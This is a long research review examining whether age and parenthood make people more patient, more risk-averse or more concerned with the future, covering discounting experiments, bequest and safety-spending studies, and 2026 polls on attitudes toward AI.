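If people are most patient in middle age, as the mortality theory in the table implies, the rise in patience before then and the fall afterward could cancel out, giving an average near zero. The review *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* mentions one study with this pattern, in which people aged 41 to 50 had lower discount rates than both younger and older adults. Other studies found no difference by age, or found that discount rates steadily rose or fell with age.

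Socioemotional selectivity theory may be right about altruism, but its prediction about patience looks wrong, at least for money. Its proponents accept this and argue that money is the wrong reward to test. Shavit and colleagues gave 120 people aged 22 to 96 boring tasks in a laboratory. Participants could swap five minutes of the tasks for something more emotionally meaningful that day, or swap a longer stretch at their next visit six months later. Older people were less willing than younger people to wait for the meaningful time, but no less willing to wait for money. The sample is small, but the result makes sense, since a grandfather may not mind waiting for a cheque but still be impatient to see his grandchildren.

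Some evidence also supports the idea that people feel closer to their future selves as they age. *Age Differences in the Temporal Patterns of Self-Continuity and Temporal Discounting* (Lu and Loeckenhoff, 2024) found that, among 461 American adults, older people's sense of connection with their past and future selves faded more slowly over spans of up to ten years. Older people also discounted money less.

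### Why self-ratings and tasks disagree

Self-ratings of risk taking fall with age, while choices between gambles barely change, so the two methods can't both be measuring the same thing well. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, compared 358 measures of risk attitudes from long-running panels. They estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error, at 0.61 for self-ratings and 0.25 for tasks such as choosing between gambles. A person who picks the risky gamble in one session may well pick the safe one a few months later.

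Random measurement error weakens correlations, halving them at a reliability of 0.25. A true correlation with age of −0.04 would then appear as −0.02. This helps to explain the weak results from tasks, but it would not hide a strong effect of age. Error also does not explain most of the disagreement between methods. Self-ratings and tasks correlated at about 0.1 or less, and differences in reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed.

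Bagaïni and colleagues think self-ratings and lottery tasks may measure different things. A person who rates her willingness to take risks can draw on years of memories about jobs, holidays and driving. In a lottery task, she sees a few sums of money and percentages in an unfamiliar setting, and her answers may depend partly on how good she is with numbers. Self-ratings can also mislead. A 75-year-old may call himself cautious because he no longer climbs ladders. He may have stopped because a fall would now hurt him more, not because his attitude to a given chance of a given injury has changed.

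Choices between gambles sometimes show the same age pattern as self-ratings. Dohmen and colleagues looked at a German experiment in which a representative sample chose between lotteries for real money, and found an age pattern similar to the one in the self-ratings. In a 2023 analysis, Bagaïni and colleagues also found a small decline in risk taking with age, a correlation of −0.06, for gambles in which people could only win.

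### Income and larger sums

Many earlier experiments used small sums and did not account for income. *Age, income, and the discounting of delayed and probabilistic rewards* (Wan, Myerson and colleagues, June 2026) reports two studies of Americans aged 20 to 80 that used imaginary rewards of $150, $2,500 and $30,000. In one study, 596 people answered questions about rewards delayed by one month to ten years. In the other, 592 people answered questions about rewards they had a 5% to 95% chance of getting.

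As in Horn and Kiss's survey, each offer depended on the previous answer. Someone who preferred $2,500 in a year to $1,250 now would next be offered $1,875 now. If they took that, the next offer would be $1,563 now. The amount reached after six choices is roughly what the delayed $2,500 is worth to them today.

Older people were more patient and more averse to risk. Age had a correlation of 0.13 with the value people put on delayed rewards and −0.10 with the value they put on uncertain rewards. Among people over 35, risk aversion rose into middle age and then levelled off. Dohmen and colleagues found a similar levelling off somewhat later, after 65.

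Wan and colleagues expected age to affect patience and risk taking most among poorer people. They reasoned that a shortage of money is stressful and pushes people to take what they can get now, but that older people are emotionally steadier and cope with it better. They tested this on participants aged 35 and over, because parents often support younger adults. Patience rose with age in households with incomes below $80,000 but did not change significantly with age above that. The curve in risk aversion was significant only in households with incomes below $50,000.

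This is weaker support than it sounds. The direct tests of whether income changed the effect of age fell short of significance in both studies, and an effect can be significant in one group but not in another even when the difference between the groups is not significant. Only 26 of the people aged 65 to 80 in the patience study had household incomes above $80,000. Anxiety and depression did not explain the pattern, although they should have if stress was the cause. Patience rose with age only among college graduates, who tend to earn more, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that age has the largest effect among people who are short of money.

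Among people over 35, patience correlated more strongly with income (0.27) than with age (0.17). Wan and colleagues also questioned each person only once, so they couldn't tell whether people become more patient as they age, and the patient 70-year-olds in their study may have been just as patient at 30.

### Age as a stand-in for preferences

Age is a poor predictor of a person's attitude to risk. The larger estimate of the decline in risk taking, 0.23 standard deviations per decade, adds up to a large difference of 0.92 standard deviations between the averages at 25 and 65. Yet if answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen 65-year-old would still be more willing to take risks than a randomly chosen 25-year-old about one time in four. With the smaller estimate of 0.08 from the 26 samples, this would happen about four times in ten.

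Age barely predicts patience, because patience varies far more within age groups than between them. Someone who guessed that the older of two random adults was more patient would be right about 51% of the time based on the pooled correlation, and 54% based on the correlation from Wan and colleagues.

If a society's median age rises by ten years, even a small average shift towards caution could decide a close vote. But this is true only if the shift applies to the question being decided, and a choice about AI has little in common with these tasks. The longest delay in the tasks was ten years, whereas the consequences of a catastrophe could last for centuries. Participants in the lottery tasks could lose only money. The decline in risk taking with age is clearest for investments. In the German panel, risk taking barely declines for health, which may be the closer comparison when lives are at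 stake.

Even a patient 80-year-old may want AI sooner, because they have fewer years left to benefit from it. The dictator game is the closest these experiments come to measuring concern for the far future, but the person who receives the money in that game is already alive.

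## Choice experiments comparing parents with other adults

The evidence on whether children make people more patient comes from experiments and surveys that compare parents with other adults at a single time, so any difference between the two groups may have existed before the parents had children. The panel studies of first births did not test this question.

### Three answers about patience

In *Are Parents Patient?*, Li and Liu (2018) found that parents were less patient than non-parents. They surveyed 283 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do online tasks for small payments, and paid them 19 cents each. Participants imagined that they were due $150 in a week, two weeks or a month, then made a series of choices that showed what immediate sum they valued equally. About half answered questions beforehand about whether they were parents, how many children they had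 and how old the youngest was. The others answered those questions at the end.

The patience score in the last column combines all three delays. It runs from 0 (the most extreme impatience) to 1 (later money is worth as much as money now).

| Group (number of people) | Value now of $150 in a week | Value now of $150 in a month | Patience score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, asked about children at the end (96) | $107 | $87 | 0.70 |
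| Non-parents, asked at the end (45) | $128 | $119 | 0.84 |
| Parents, asked about children first (90) | $108 | $102 | 0.73 |
| Non-parents, asked first (52) | $122 | $103 | 0.78 |

Non-parents were less patient when they answered the questions about children first, but the order had no significant effect on parents. The remaining gap between parents and non-parents was not significant.

Li and Liu suggest that parents prefer money now because a delayed payment might never come, and that the questions made non-parents similarly cautious. They speculate that the questions did not affect parents because parents were already about as impatient as they could be. This is hard to accept, since lower scores mean more impatience and the parents' scores averaged at least 0.70 on a scale that goes down to 0.

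The answers also look odd as a measure of patience. Parents who had not yet answered the questions about children would give up $43 on average to avoid waiting a week, but only another $19 to avoid waiting three more weeks. A steady discount rate can't produce that pattern. People might answer this way if they doubt they will ever get the money, since that doubt applies to even a short delay, or if they find immediate cash especially attractive. About two-thirds of the gap between parents and non-parents was already present with a one-week delay.

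Mothers in Indian villages were more patient than other women, according to *Women, Children and Patience* (Bauer and Chytilová, 2009). In the study, 540 people from 18 villages in the state of Karnataka chose between 250 rupees the next day, roughly a week's wage, and a larger sum, from 265 to 375 rupees, three months later. The researchers paid one in five participants according to one of their choices. On average, people wanted about 24% more to wait three months. Women with no children under 18 wanted 25% more, women with one child wanted 20% more, and women with three or four wanted the least. Bauer and Chytilová found no such pattern among men. They also mention that everyone got a free lunch at the session, which the men ate immediately and most of the women took home to share with their children.

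Bauer and Chytilová argue against the explanation that patient women simply have more children. If patience led to larger families, women with many grown-up children should be patient too, but patience was linked only to children under 18, not to the number of adult children. The argument is reasonable, though it can't rule out other differences between women with children at home and women of the same age without them.

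In the journal version of the study, Bauer and Chytilová (2013) analysed only the married participants. Wives were more patient than their husbands in couples with small children, but equally patient in couples without children. According to Horn and Kiss, the published link between children and patience was significant only in families with below-median wealth and mainly concerned sons. The 2009 version found no difference between sons and daughters, so the finer details are probably unreliable.

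Horn and Kiss then looked for the Indian pattern in their Hungarian survey. Across the whole sample, the correlation between patience and the number of children was −0.02. Among women under 40 with below-median incomes, it was 0.18, in the same direction as in India. But there were only 56 such women, and the result could easily be due to chance.

Among women under 40 in general, the link between having children and patience weakened once Horn and Kiss accounted for marital status. Single women were less patient than the others, and the difference was more than twice as large as that between university graduates and people with only elementary schooling. Almost 90% of the single women were childless, while 70% of the others had at least one child, so comparing young mothers with childless women is largely comparing women with and without partners. Horn and Kiss conclude that if anything makes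 people more patient, it is having a partner and not having children. One of their estimates does not fit this conclusion perfectly, because single women with children were more patient than single women without, and one child offset about two-thirds of the gap associated with being single. But very few of the single women were mothers.

### How money, partners and trust could explain the conflict

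Poverty can make parents look either impatient or patient, depending on what they can do with the money. People who are behind on rent need cash today, and having children makes it easier to fall behind. Li and Liu adjusted for age but not income, so the parents in their study may have looked impatient because they were shorter of money. In Karnataka, the later payment offered up to 50% interest over three months, which was an unusually good way for a poor mother to save for school fees or a doctor's bill. Bauer and Chytilová also cite research on married women who join savings groups to stop their husbands from spending money immediately, and a payment due in three months would serve the same purpose. But the link between children and patience was no weaker when they accounted for how much say each woman had in household decisions, so protecting money from husbands is unlikely to be the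 main explanation.

Marital status could make mothers look patient in any survey that mixes single and partnered women, and it probably did so in Hungary. It can't explain the published Indian result, because everyone in that sample was married. It also doesn't easily explain the American-dollar experiment. If people with partners tend to be more patient, parents in that experiment should have looked more patient than non-parents, unless many of them were raising children alone.

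The studies also differed in how much trust they required. Li and Liu compared money now with money later, and nobody guaranteed the later sum. In India, the head of a local charity, a village leader and a familiar social worker signed a certificate for each future payment. The earlier payment came the next day, so participants had to trust the organisers whichever they chose. The main Hungarian measure compared money in a year with money in a year and a month, so both options required about the same trust. Parents looked impatient only in Li and Liu's study, where distrust could most easily have affected the answers.

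That fits Li and Liu's own explanation, with two complications. Horn and Kiss also compared money today with money in a month, and again found no link with children. The Indian charity paid school fees and medical costs for about 5,000 children in the region, so mothers may have had particular reason to trust it. Bauer and Chytilová asked whether most people can be trusted and found no significant link between the answers and patience, but a mother who distrusts strangers may still trust a charity that pays for her son's schooling.

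Parenthood itself may have had no effect on patience in any of the three studies. Whether participants were paid for their choices is probably not the most important difference between the studies, since Horn and Kiss cite evidence that people answer such questions in much the same way whether or not the money is real. A bigger limitation is that the longest delay between payments was three months. Even when the earlier payment was a year away, participants only chose whether to wait one or three months more.

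### Reminders of parenthood

Because researchers can't randomly assign people to have children, some experiments randomly assign them to think about parenthood before answering questions. *The vigilant parent* (Eibach and Mock, 2011) tested whether the parental role makes people more careful in this way. Eibach and Mock reasoned that parents have to protect children from danger, so thinking of oneself as a parent should bring danger to mind. In the first experiment, parents who had been thinking about their role perceived more risk and made more cautious choices than parents who had not. In the second, parents who had been thinking about their role trusted strangers less. Like Gazmararian's exercises, these experiments measure the effect of thinking about parenthood, not of being a parent.

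They also belong to research on social priming, the idea that a passing cue can change what people think or do next, and this research has a very poor replication record. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 attempts to repeat such experiments as exactly as possible. Only 17% produced a significant effect in the original direction. The attempts succeeded in 12 of the 18 cases where one of the original researchers took part, and in none of the 52 cases where the team was independent. The average effect in the independent attempts was practically zero. Some of the original findings concerned attitudes close to those at issue here. For example, *The influence of mortality and socioeconomic status on risk and delayed rewards* reports two failed attempts in Britain to reproduce an earlier result in which a reminder of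 mortality affected risk taking and patience.

Later experiments on parenthood have not given consistent support either. For *A Relational Identity-Based Solution to Group Polarization* (Zeng, 2021), 120 American parents wrote about their relationship with their children in August 2020, while another 117 listed everything they had eaten and drunk in the past 12 hours. Both groups then read the same facts about COVID-19. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated the risk at 5.34 and the second at 5.27, which is no real difference. Among Republicans the ratings were 4.87 and 4.31, but the sample included fewer than 100 Republicans. Writing about their relationship with their children made fathers more willing to keep their distance from others and wear masks, and mothers slightly less willing.

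Eibach and Mock reported that reminders of parenthood had an effect among parents in general. Zeng found an effect on perceived risk only among Republican parents. Li and Liu, who borrowed the method of changing the order of the questions, found an effect only among people without children. If these reminders reliably made people cautious, the effect should not appear in a different group each time.

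*Being a Parent Together* describes an experiment with about 200 people that measured social ties rather than caution. Parents reminded of their role felt more connected to other people than other parents did (77 points versus 61), but no closer to their own future selves. The experiment used the same kind of reminder, so its results call for the same caution. If they hold up, thinking about one's children may increase concern for others without increasing patience.

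*Feel Safe to Take More Risks?* draws on risk-sensitivity theory, which holds that people gamble when safe choices are unlikely to meet their needs. A father who has £500 and needs £2,000 by Friday may do better with a risky bet than with a savings account. Children increase what a household needs, so parents could be more willing than other people to take risks when money is short, and less willing when it isn't.

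### Living with fallout

Parents' choices in financial gambles may not predict well how they respond to physical danger. In *Gender and life-stage dependent reactions to the risk of radioactive contamination*, Rasmussen, Ewald and Sterner (2020) asked 2,291 Swedish adults to imagine that fallout from a nuclear accident had reached their neighbourhood, and that the authorities had cleaned it up and declared the area safe. Respondents said how worried they would be about radioactive substances at home and how likely they would be to keep living there. The paper is subtitled a survey experiment, but everyone read the same scenario, so it compares different kinds of people.

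On a scale from 1 to 5, people with children at home rated their worry at 3.57 on average, and others rated theirs at 3.42. The gap between women (3.76) and men (3.18) was about four times as large. People with children at home were also less inclined to stay, and people aged 60 or over were more inclined to stay than younger adults.

The study's tables show a firmer result for worry than for moving away, although its summary presents the two as equally firm. After Rasmussen and colleagues accounted for age, gender, income, education, distance from a nuclear plant and a few other characteristics, people with children at home still had about 36% higher odds of giving a more worried answer. (The tables label these estimates as odds ratios, but some are negative, which an odds ratio cannot be, so they are presumably logarithms.) For moving away, the estimate was smaller and compatible with no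 effect. Older people's greater willingness to stay remained significant, but their lower level of worry did not. Together, these characteristics explained less than 3% of the variation in the answers.

The survey defined family situation by whether children lived in the household, so a 65-year-old with three grown-up children counted as having none. This definition is right if parents worry only while they have a child to protect at home, but it can't show whether parenthood changes people permanently.

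Even the greater worry doesn't necessarily mean a different attitude to risk. Rasmussen and colleagues cite an estimate that a newborn girl's lifetime risk of cancer from a given level of fallout is 4.5 times that of a 30-year-old woman. A mother may worry more than her childless neighbour because her child is more vulnerable, even if both adults feel the same about a given danger. Distrust doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the results hardly changed when the researchers accounted for how far people trusted the authorities to give correct information about the clean-up.

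### Gambles with death

Health economists often ask people to weigh illness against death so that the benefits of treatments can be measured on a common scale. In *Impact of caregiver and parenting status on time trade-off and standard gamble*, Matza, Boye and colleagues (2014) reanalysed three sets of such interviews with 364 people in London, Edinburgh and San Francisco. Of these, 106 had someone who depended on them for care, including 83 parents of dependent children.

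The interviewers used two methods. In a time trade-off, a person chooses between ten years with an illness and a shorter period in full health followed by death. If someone considers seven healthy years as good as ten years with severe arthritis, the illness scores 7/10, or 0.7. In a standard gamble, the person chooses between ten years with the illness for certain and a gamble that brings ten years of full health with probability *p* and death with probability 1 − *p*. The interviewer changes *p* until the person has no preference, and that *p* is the score. If the person would accept at most a 20% risk of death, the illness scores 0.8.

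Higher scores therefore mean less willingness to give up time or risk death. The article's paragraphs on parents alone describe parents as having lower scores than other people, but also as being less willing to give up time or risk death. "Lower" is almost certainly a mistake, because the article's summary and its tables for carers both show higher scores.

Only the 80 people in the London arthritis interviews did the standard gamble. The table converts their average scores into the risk of death they would accept and how many years out of ten they would give up.

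| Condition | Risk of death accepted: carers | Risk of death accepted: others | Years given up: carers | Years given up: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild arthritis | 7% | 10% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Moderate arthritis | 11% | 16% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Moderate arthritis with stomach upsets | 12% | 19% | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Severe arthritis | 21% | 39% | 3.1 | 4.7 |

Carers would accept about half as much risk of death as others to escape severe arthritis. This is the only statistically significant difference in the gambles. It comes from 24 carers and 40 others, because the averages leave out people who considered the condition worse than death, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 percentage points. The method also can't measure small risks. The probabilities changed in steps of 10%, and anyone who refused to gamble got a score of 0.95, as if they would accept a 5% risk, so the scores can't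 distinguish a person who would accept a 1 in 100 chance of death from one who would accept none.

In the time trade-offs, carers gave up less time on average than the other participants for all 23 conditions in the three sets of interviews. This is weaker evidence than 23 separate results would be, because the same people in San Francisco rated 16 versions of schizophrenia that differed only in the side effects of treatment. The difference was significant for seven of the 23 conditions, including all three versions of attention-deficit disorder in the second British group. Adjusting for the characteristics on which the groups differed, such as gender and marital status, did not remove these differences. However, income was not among the characteristics compared, and all the participants had answered advertisements, so the carers may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could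 not see.

The time trade-off involves no gamble, so risk aversion can't explain why carers gave up less time. They may have had more reason to stay alive. Matza and colleagues recall that parents in earlier interviews said they wanted to live long enough to see a child's wedding or graduation. The pattern was similar for all parents, including those whose children no longer depended on them. Patience could also contribute, because the years a person gives up are the last of the ten, and an impatient person would miss them less. In the gamble, a stronger wish to stay alive would make people refuse risks of death even if they were willing to take risks with money. This could help explain why carers look cautious here although the evidence on parents and financial risk is mixed.

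The standard gamble is the most similar of these tasks to the question of acceptable risk from AI, because participants state the highest chance of death they would accept in exchange for a benefit. But they were risking only their own lives. A mother who refuses the gamble so that her son will not grow up without her assumes that he will survive. She might accept even less risk if the same disaster would kill them both, or more if the benefit included a cure for an illness he has.

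## What savings, bequests and spending on safety show

People can say in a survey that they care about the future without giving anything up, but to leave money to an heir they have to give up spending it on themselves. Economists have therefore studied the savings of retired people for evidence of concern about those who outlive them. If parents care more about the future than people without children do, they should spend their savings more slowly in old age.

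But the size of an estate doesn't show whether its owner had a bequest motive, the wish to have something left at death, because some people die with money they never meant to leave to anyone. Suppose a 75-year-old widow has $200,000 and wants it to last until she is 100. Ignoring interest, she can spend $8,000 a year. If she dies at 80, her heirs get $160,000, although she may never have thought about them. Economists call this an accidental bequest. Someone who keeps a reserve for nursing-home bills and never needs it also leaves one.

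### How fast parents and childless people spend

Hurd (1987), in *Savings of the Elderly and Desired Bequests*, tried to separate saving for bequests from saving for a long life by comparing older people with and without children. Either group might live to 100, so any extra saving by the parents should reflect a wish to leave something to their children. Over ten years both groups spent down their wealth, but the parents did so faster, even after he accounted for differences in initial income and wealth. He concluded that the data did not support a bequest motive.

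That conclusion assumes that childless people don't want to leave anything. Kopczuk and Lupton (2007), in *To Leave or Not to Leave*, dropped this assumption. They used interviews from 1995 to 2000 with single, retired Americans aged about 70 and over, and calculated each person's spending by subtracting saving from income. Their model used each person's wealth, pension and chance of dying to predict their spending over time, both with and without a bequest motive. They then estimated how common the motive would have to be to explain what people actually spent.

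With Hurd's assumption restored, the model predicted that parents would spend only 0.2% less than childless people. But it fitted the data much worse, and it could explain people's spending only if they cared at least twice as much about their welfare two years later as about their welfare now. Without the assumption, about 75% of people appeared to have a bequest motive, and they spent about 25% less than those without one.

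The motive was only somewhat more common among parents. The table compares Kopczuk and Lupton's estimate with what people in their sample expected to leave, and with the answers members of an American pension fund gave in a survey for Laitner and Juster's 1996 study.

| Measure | With children | Without children |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of having a bequest motive | 79% | 63% |
| Own estimate of the chance of leaving more than $10,000 | 36% | 39% |
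| Pension-fund members who said they wanted to leave a bequest | 45% | 23% |

The 16-point gap in the first row is significant only at the 10% level, partly because just 203 of the 1,126 people in the analysis had no children. The second row mixes intended and accidental bequests, and childless people may expect to have more left over. Only the last row is about what people say they want, and there the gap is wide. So parents may well be keener to leave a bequest, though this is hard to see in their spending.

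Comparing people after 70 also misses most of what parents give their children. A couple who have paid for two children's food, housing and university have already given a great deal by the time they retire, and may feel that they have done enough. A childless neighbour with the same savings has made no such payments. If both households then spend at the same rate, that doesn't show they have given equally to the next generation over their lives.

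A bequest motive also does not have to be altruistic. In the dynastic model, parents count a child's welfare as part of their own, so they should leave more to a struggling child than to a rich one. Kopczuk and Lupton cite Wilhelm's study of American tax records, which found that bequests did not follow this pattern. In their own data, parents whose children were at least as well off as themselves seemed less likely to have a bequest motive, as altruism would predict, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They also tested whether parents use bequests to reward children for help in old age, by looking at how many children lived within ten miles. Each additional nearby child raised the probability of a bequest motive by only about five percentage points, which was not statistically significant either.

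### Separating heirs from nursing-home bills

The fear of medical bills is harder to rule out as a reason for saving in the United States, where long-term care can use up a lifetime's savings. Kopczuk and Lupton argue that it doesn't explain their result, because people with private health insurance, who need less of a reserve, were more likely to spend as if they had a bequest motive. However, De Nardi, French and colleagues estimate in *Why Do Couples and Singles Save during Retirement* (2025) that most retired American households save more for medical expenses than for bequests. Richer households and couples, who hold most of the wealth, save more for bequests.

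Medical costs could also hide a real difference between parents and other people. A childless widow may keep a larger reserve because she has no daughter to look after her, and so spend as slowly as a mother who is saving for her children.

Norway offers a better test because the state pays for nearly all long-term care, apart from charges based mainly on income. *Saving after Retirement and Preferences for Residual Wealth* (Fella, Holm and Pugh, 2024) used tax records from 2005 to 2013 on about 265,000 households a year, headed by people aged 70 to 90. About 14% of them had no children. The researchers counted gifts made during life as part of wealth, so that parents who gave money early would not look like heavy spenders.

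In Norway, wealth stayed level or rose after age 70, whereas a standard model without a bequest motive predicts a steep fall. Fella and colleagues calculate that without a bequest motive, average wealth at 85 would have been about $300,000 instead of $1.3 million. Wealth rose faster among childless households than among parents, but the poorest fifth of the childless accounted for this difference. The other four-fifths followed almost the same path as parents.

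The model describes the satisfaction of leaving an after-tax bequest *b* as

v(b) = m · (k + b)^(1−θ) / (1−θ)

where θ is the same curvature that describes risk aversion, here set at 2. The number *m* is the weight on leaving money, and *k* determines how well off someone must be before leaving any becomes attractive. Fella and colleagues estimated *m* at 1.19 million for households with children and 1.43 million for those without. The second figure has a standard error of 1.13 million, but at this size even a large error makes little difference to behaviour. With either value, a single person with $100,000 who was certain to die at the end of the year would spend less than $1,000 and leave the rest.

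Fella and colleagues reasonably doubt that people without children care that much about their heirs. They note that children and grandchildren received 86% of what single parents left in 2013, and think people are unlikely to feel as strongly about other relatives as about their own children. They conclude that something besides altruism must be keeping people from spending. It could be the status that comes with wealth. It could also be inertia, since 88% of the households owned their homes, and people who stay put while house prices rise will die richer without having decided to. But housing can't be the whole explanation, because financial wealth also rose with age, and so did the wealth of renters.

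What people do when they learn that they may die soon is better evidence of intention. Kværner (2023), in *How large are bequest motives*, studied 700,000 people around the time of a serious diagnosis. The worse the diagnosis, the more they transferred to the next generation. Someone who had been saving only in case of a long life could have spent the money on themselves instead. The size of the transfers did not depend on how much care from relatives the illness required, so people were probably not just paying their children for help.

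### What parents pay for a child's safety

Spending on safety gives a more direct measure of how people value lives. Economists express it as the value per statistical life, which is the amount someone would pay for a small reduction in the risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. Suppose a father would pay $500 for a car with better airbags, which cuts his chance of dying in a crash from 3 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The reduction is 1 in 10,000, so his value per statistical life is

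$500 ÷ 0.0001 = $5 million.

If 10,000 people like him each paid $500, they would spend $5 million in total and could expect one fewer death, though none of them would have put a price on a particular person's life.

For adults, much of the evidence comes from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs. Children don't have wages, so researchers rely on what adults pay, or say they would pay, to protect them. Robinson, Raich and colleagues (2019), in *Valuing Children's Fatality Risk Reductions*, reviewed such studies and found values for a child between 0.6 and 2.9 times the value for an adult, with most estimates above 1.5. If those ratios applied to the father in the example, he would pay between $300 and $1,450 for the same reduction in his daughter's risk. An earlier version of the review gave a range of 1.2 to 3.0, so the lower end seems to depend on which studies are included. Some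 of the studies suggest that the gap narrows as the child grows up, but others don't.

A ratio near 2 could reflect children's longer remaining lives rather than parents caring twice as much about their children as about themselves. An 8-year-old might have 75 years left to live and her 40-year-old father 42. If he valued every year of life equally, whether his or hers, he would pay 1.8 times as much to protect her. Some people have proposed that governments use higher values for children for this reason. Kniesner and Viscusi (2024), in *A Tale of the Tails*, object that such a premium would be inconsistent with estimates based on people's actual behaviour.

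Parents aren't always willing to pay more to reduce their child's risk than their own. *Baseline risk and marginal willingness to pay for health risk reduction* reports that parents would pay the same amount for a given further reduction in either person's risk of heart disease. This fits a model in which parents can lower both risks themselves. In such a model, a parent who worries more about the child may already have done more to protect the child, and the greater worry would not show in how much the parent would pay for a little more protection.

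Children also change what adults will pay to protect their own health. A survey by Cameron, DeShazo and Johnson (2010), *The effect of children on adult demands for health-risk reductions*, found that younger parents would pay more than younger non-parents to reduce their own risks, and more again with each additional young child. Middle-aged adults would pay less if there were teenagers at home, and less still with each additional teenager. The amounts also depended on how long it would be before the adult fell ill and whether there would still be children in the household by then.

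One interpretation is that parents of young children look after themselves partly because someone depends on them, which is also a plausible reason why the carers in Matza and colleagues' interviews were less willing to risk death. Teenagers are closer to independence, but they are also expensive, and a mother of three teenagers may have little left to spend on her own health, however much she wants to live. A payment reflects both what someone wants and what they can afford, so the fall doesn't show that parents of teenagers are less worried about dying.

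### From small risks to extinction

A value per statistical life is reliable only for small changes in risk. If it also held for large changes, the father who pays $500 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk would pay $500,000 to avoid a 10% risk and $5 million to avoid certain death, but he probably doesn't have either sum. The textbook chapter *Valuing Life* makes a similar distinction, noting that society disapproves of suicide but accepts that people drive small cars when larger ones would be safer. Even for ordinary illnesses, the payment per unit of risk isn't constant. In the heart-disease study, when the initial risk was 40% below average, parents would pay at least 70% more for the same further reduction. A decision about AI might also require people to accept a risk in return for a benefit, instead of paying to avoid one. Someone who would pay all they have, $5 million, to avoid certain death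 might not accept any sum to die.

The savings data show that many people without children leave money to those who outlive them, and the pension-fund survey suggests that nearly a quarter want to. This is evidence against the claim that childless people have no stake in the future. But most heirs are already alive when the will is written, so a man who leaves his house to a niece has not shown any concern for people born in 2150. Extinction would also leave nobody to inherit. That would be a terrible loss to someone who saves because they care about their heirs, but it might mean little to someone who just likes being wealthy. The evidence on bequests therefore applies to extinction only if most people save because they care about their heirs, and the Norwegian results make that doubtful.

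The evidence on safety suggests that parents' caution may be strongest when the child is the one at risk. Parents usually pay more to protect a child than to protect themselves, whereas having children can raise or lower what they pay for their own safety. In an extinction, parents and children would die together, along with everyone else. If the losses simply add up, a mother of two who values each child's safety at twice her own would count the deaths in her family as five times as bad as her own death. The losses may not add up this way, because part of what she fears may be living on without her children. By the same calculation, a childless woman would count extinction as only as bad as her own death, but this assumes that she doesn't mind what happens to anyone else.

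## What polls show about AI attitudes by age and parenthood

Polls measure attitudes toward AI directly, rather than inferring them from answers about lotteries or savings. The polling company YouGov compared American parents with other adults in two surveys of about 1,100 people each in spring 2026. Among parents of children under 18, 44% expected AI to have a positive effect on their own lives, compared with 27% of other adults. Parents were also more likely to feel hopeful about advances in AI (34% against 21%) and excited (28% against 13%). They were three times as likely to have a great deal of trust in AI to make ethical decisions, though only 12% did.

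This is the opposite of what one would expect if having children made people wary of AI. The 17-point gap is probably too large to be sampling error, since the 31% figure for all adults implies that parents made up roughly a quarter of the sample, or about 250 people. But parents were less optimistic about education, with 37% expecting AI to worsen it for children born this year and 30% expecting AI to improve it.

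Surveys of parents alone show more pessimism. Capita's *Parents Fear AI, But the Risk to Families Is Not Evenly Distributed* (2025) describes an October 2025 survey, also run with YouGov, of parents with children under 12. Only 19% expected AI to increase their family's long-term economic security, while 44% expected a decrease. Stone (2026), writing for the Institute for Family Studies, reports that about 40% of parents worry about how AI will affect their children's careers. Parents worried far more about technology than about how climate change might affect their children. In March, Common Sense Media (2026) found that under half of parents believed AI would benefit society, compared with over half of children aged 12 to 17.

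None of these surveys included adults without children, so they can't show whether parents are more pessimistic than other adults. They also asked different questions, and a mother may expect AI to save her an hour a day and still fear that it will take her son's first job.

### How age could produce the gap

Most parents of children under 18 are between 25 and 54. "Other adults" include students, childless people of all ages, parents whose children have grown up, and most retired people. Retired people make up 22% of American adults, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). If older people expect less from AI, parents will look more optimistic than other adults even if having children makes no difference.

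The invented figures in this table produce the same overall result as YouGov's survey.

| | Parents of children under 18 | Other adults |
|---|---|---|
| Under 55: share expecting a positive effect | 46% of 950 people | 50% of 400 people |
| 55 and over: share expecting a positive effect | 10% of 50 people | 12% of 600 people |
| All ages | 44% | 27% |

Parents are slightly less optimistic than other adults in both age groups, but far more optimistic overall because nearly all of them are in the younger group. If other adults had the same figures as parents in each age group, 46% and 10%, parents would still be more optimistic overall, by 20 points.

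Real age differences are smaller than those in this example. In February 2026 Pew asked 5,119 adults how AI would affect them personally over the next 20 years. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26% of people aged 30 to 49 expected a positive effect, the highest share of any age group, compared with 17% of people aged 65 and over, the lowest. Even if every parent were in the first group and every other adult in the second, age would produce a gap of only 9 points. Pew's respondents could also answer "equally positive and negative", and fewer of them gave a positive answer than in YouGov's survey. Scaling the gap up to allow for this gives about 12 points, which is still less than 17 points.

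Age therefore probably explains part of YouGov's gap but not all of it. This is a rough test, because the two companies recruit people differently and the age groups are broad. YouGov's article compares fathers with mothers but doesn't compare parents with other adults of the same age. The detailed tables in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divide respondents by age, party and use of AI, but not by whether they have children.

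Parents' greater use of AI could explain some of the rest. In YouGov's surveys, 39% of parents had asked AI for advice on a personal matter, compared with 25% of all adults, and 34% of parents had used it to help with homework. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to be good for the United States, compared with 9% of people who had not used it in the past month. People who like AI may use it more. But if parents start using AI to help with homework and come to like it, having children does make them more optimistic, for a reason unrelated to how much they value the future.

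Parents' views also differ widely by age and sex. In Capita's survey, 27% of parents aged 18 to 33 expected AI to make their family more secure, compared with just under 10% of parents over 45. Fathers were twice as likely as mothers to expect this (26% against 13%).

### Differences between age groups

The table combines Pew's figures on personal effects with answers from two Annenberg surveys of about 1,300 adults each. Annenberg asked the medical question in February and March 2026 and its other questions in June and July.

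| Share who think that... | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will affect them positively (Pew) | 20% | 26% | 24% | 17% |
| AI will affect them negatively (Pew) | 37% | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| AI will be bad for the United States | 47% | 42% | 40% | 30% |
| AI will be good for medical research | 43% | 55% | 63% | 63% |
| AI will be bad for children's safety online | 66% | 60% | 63% | 57% |
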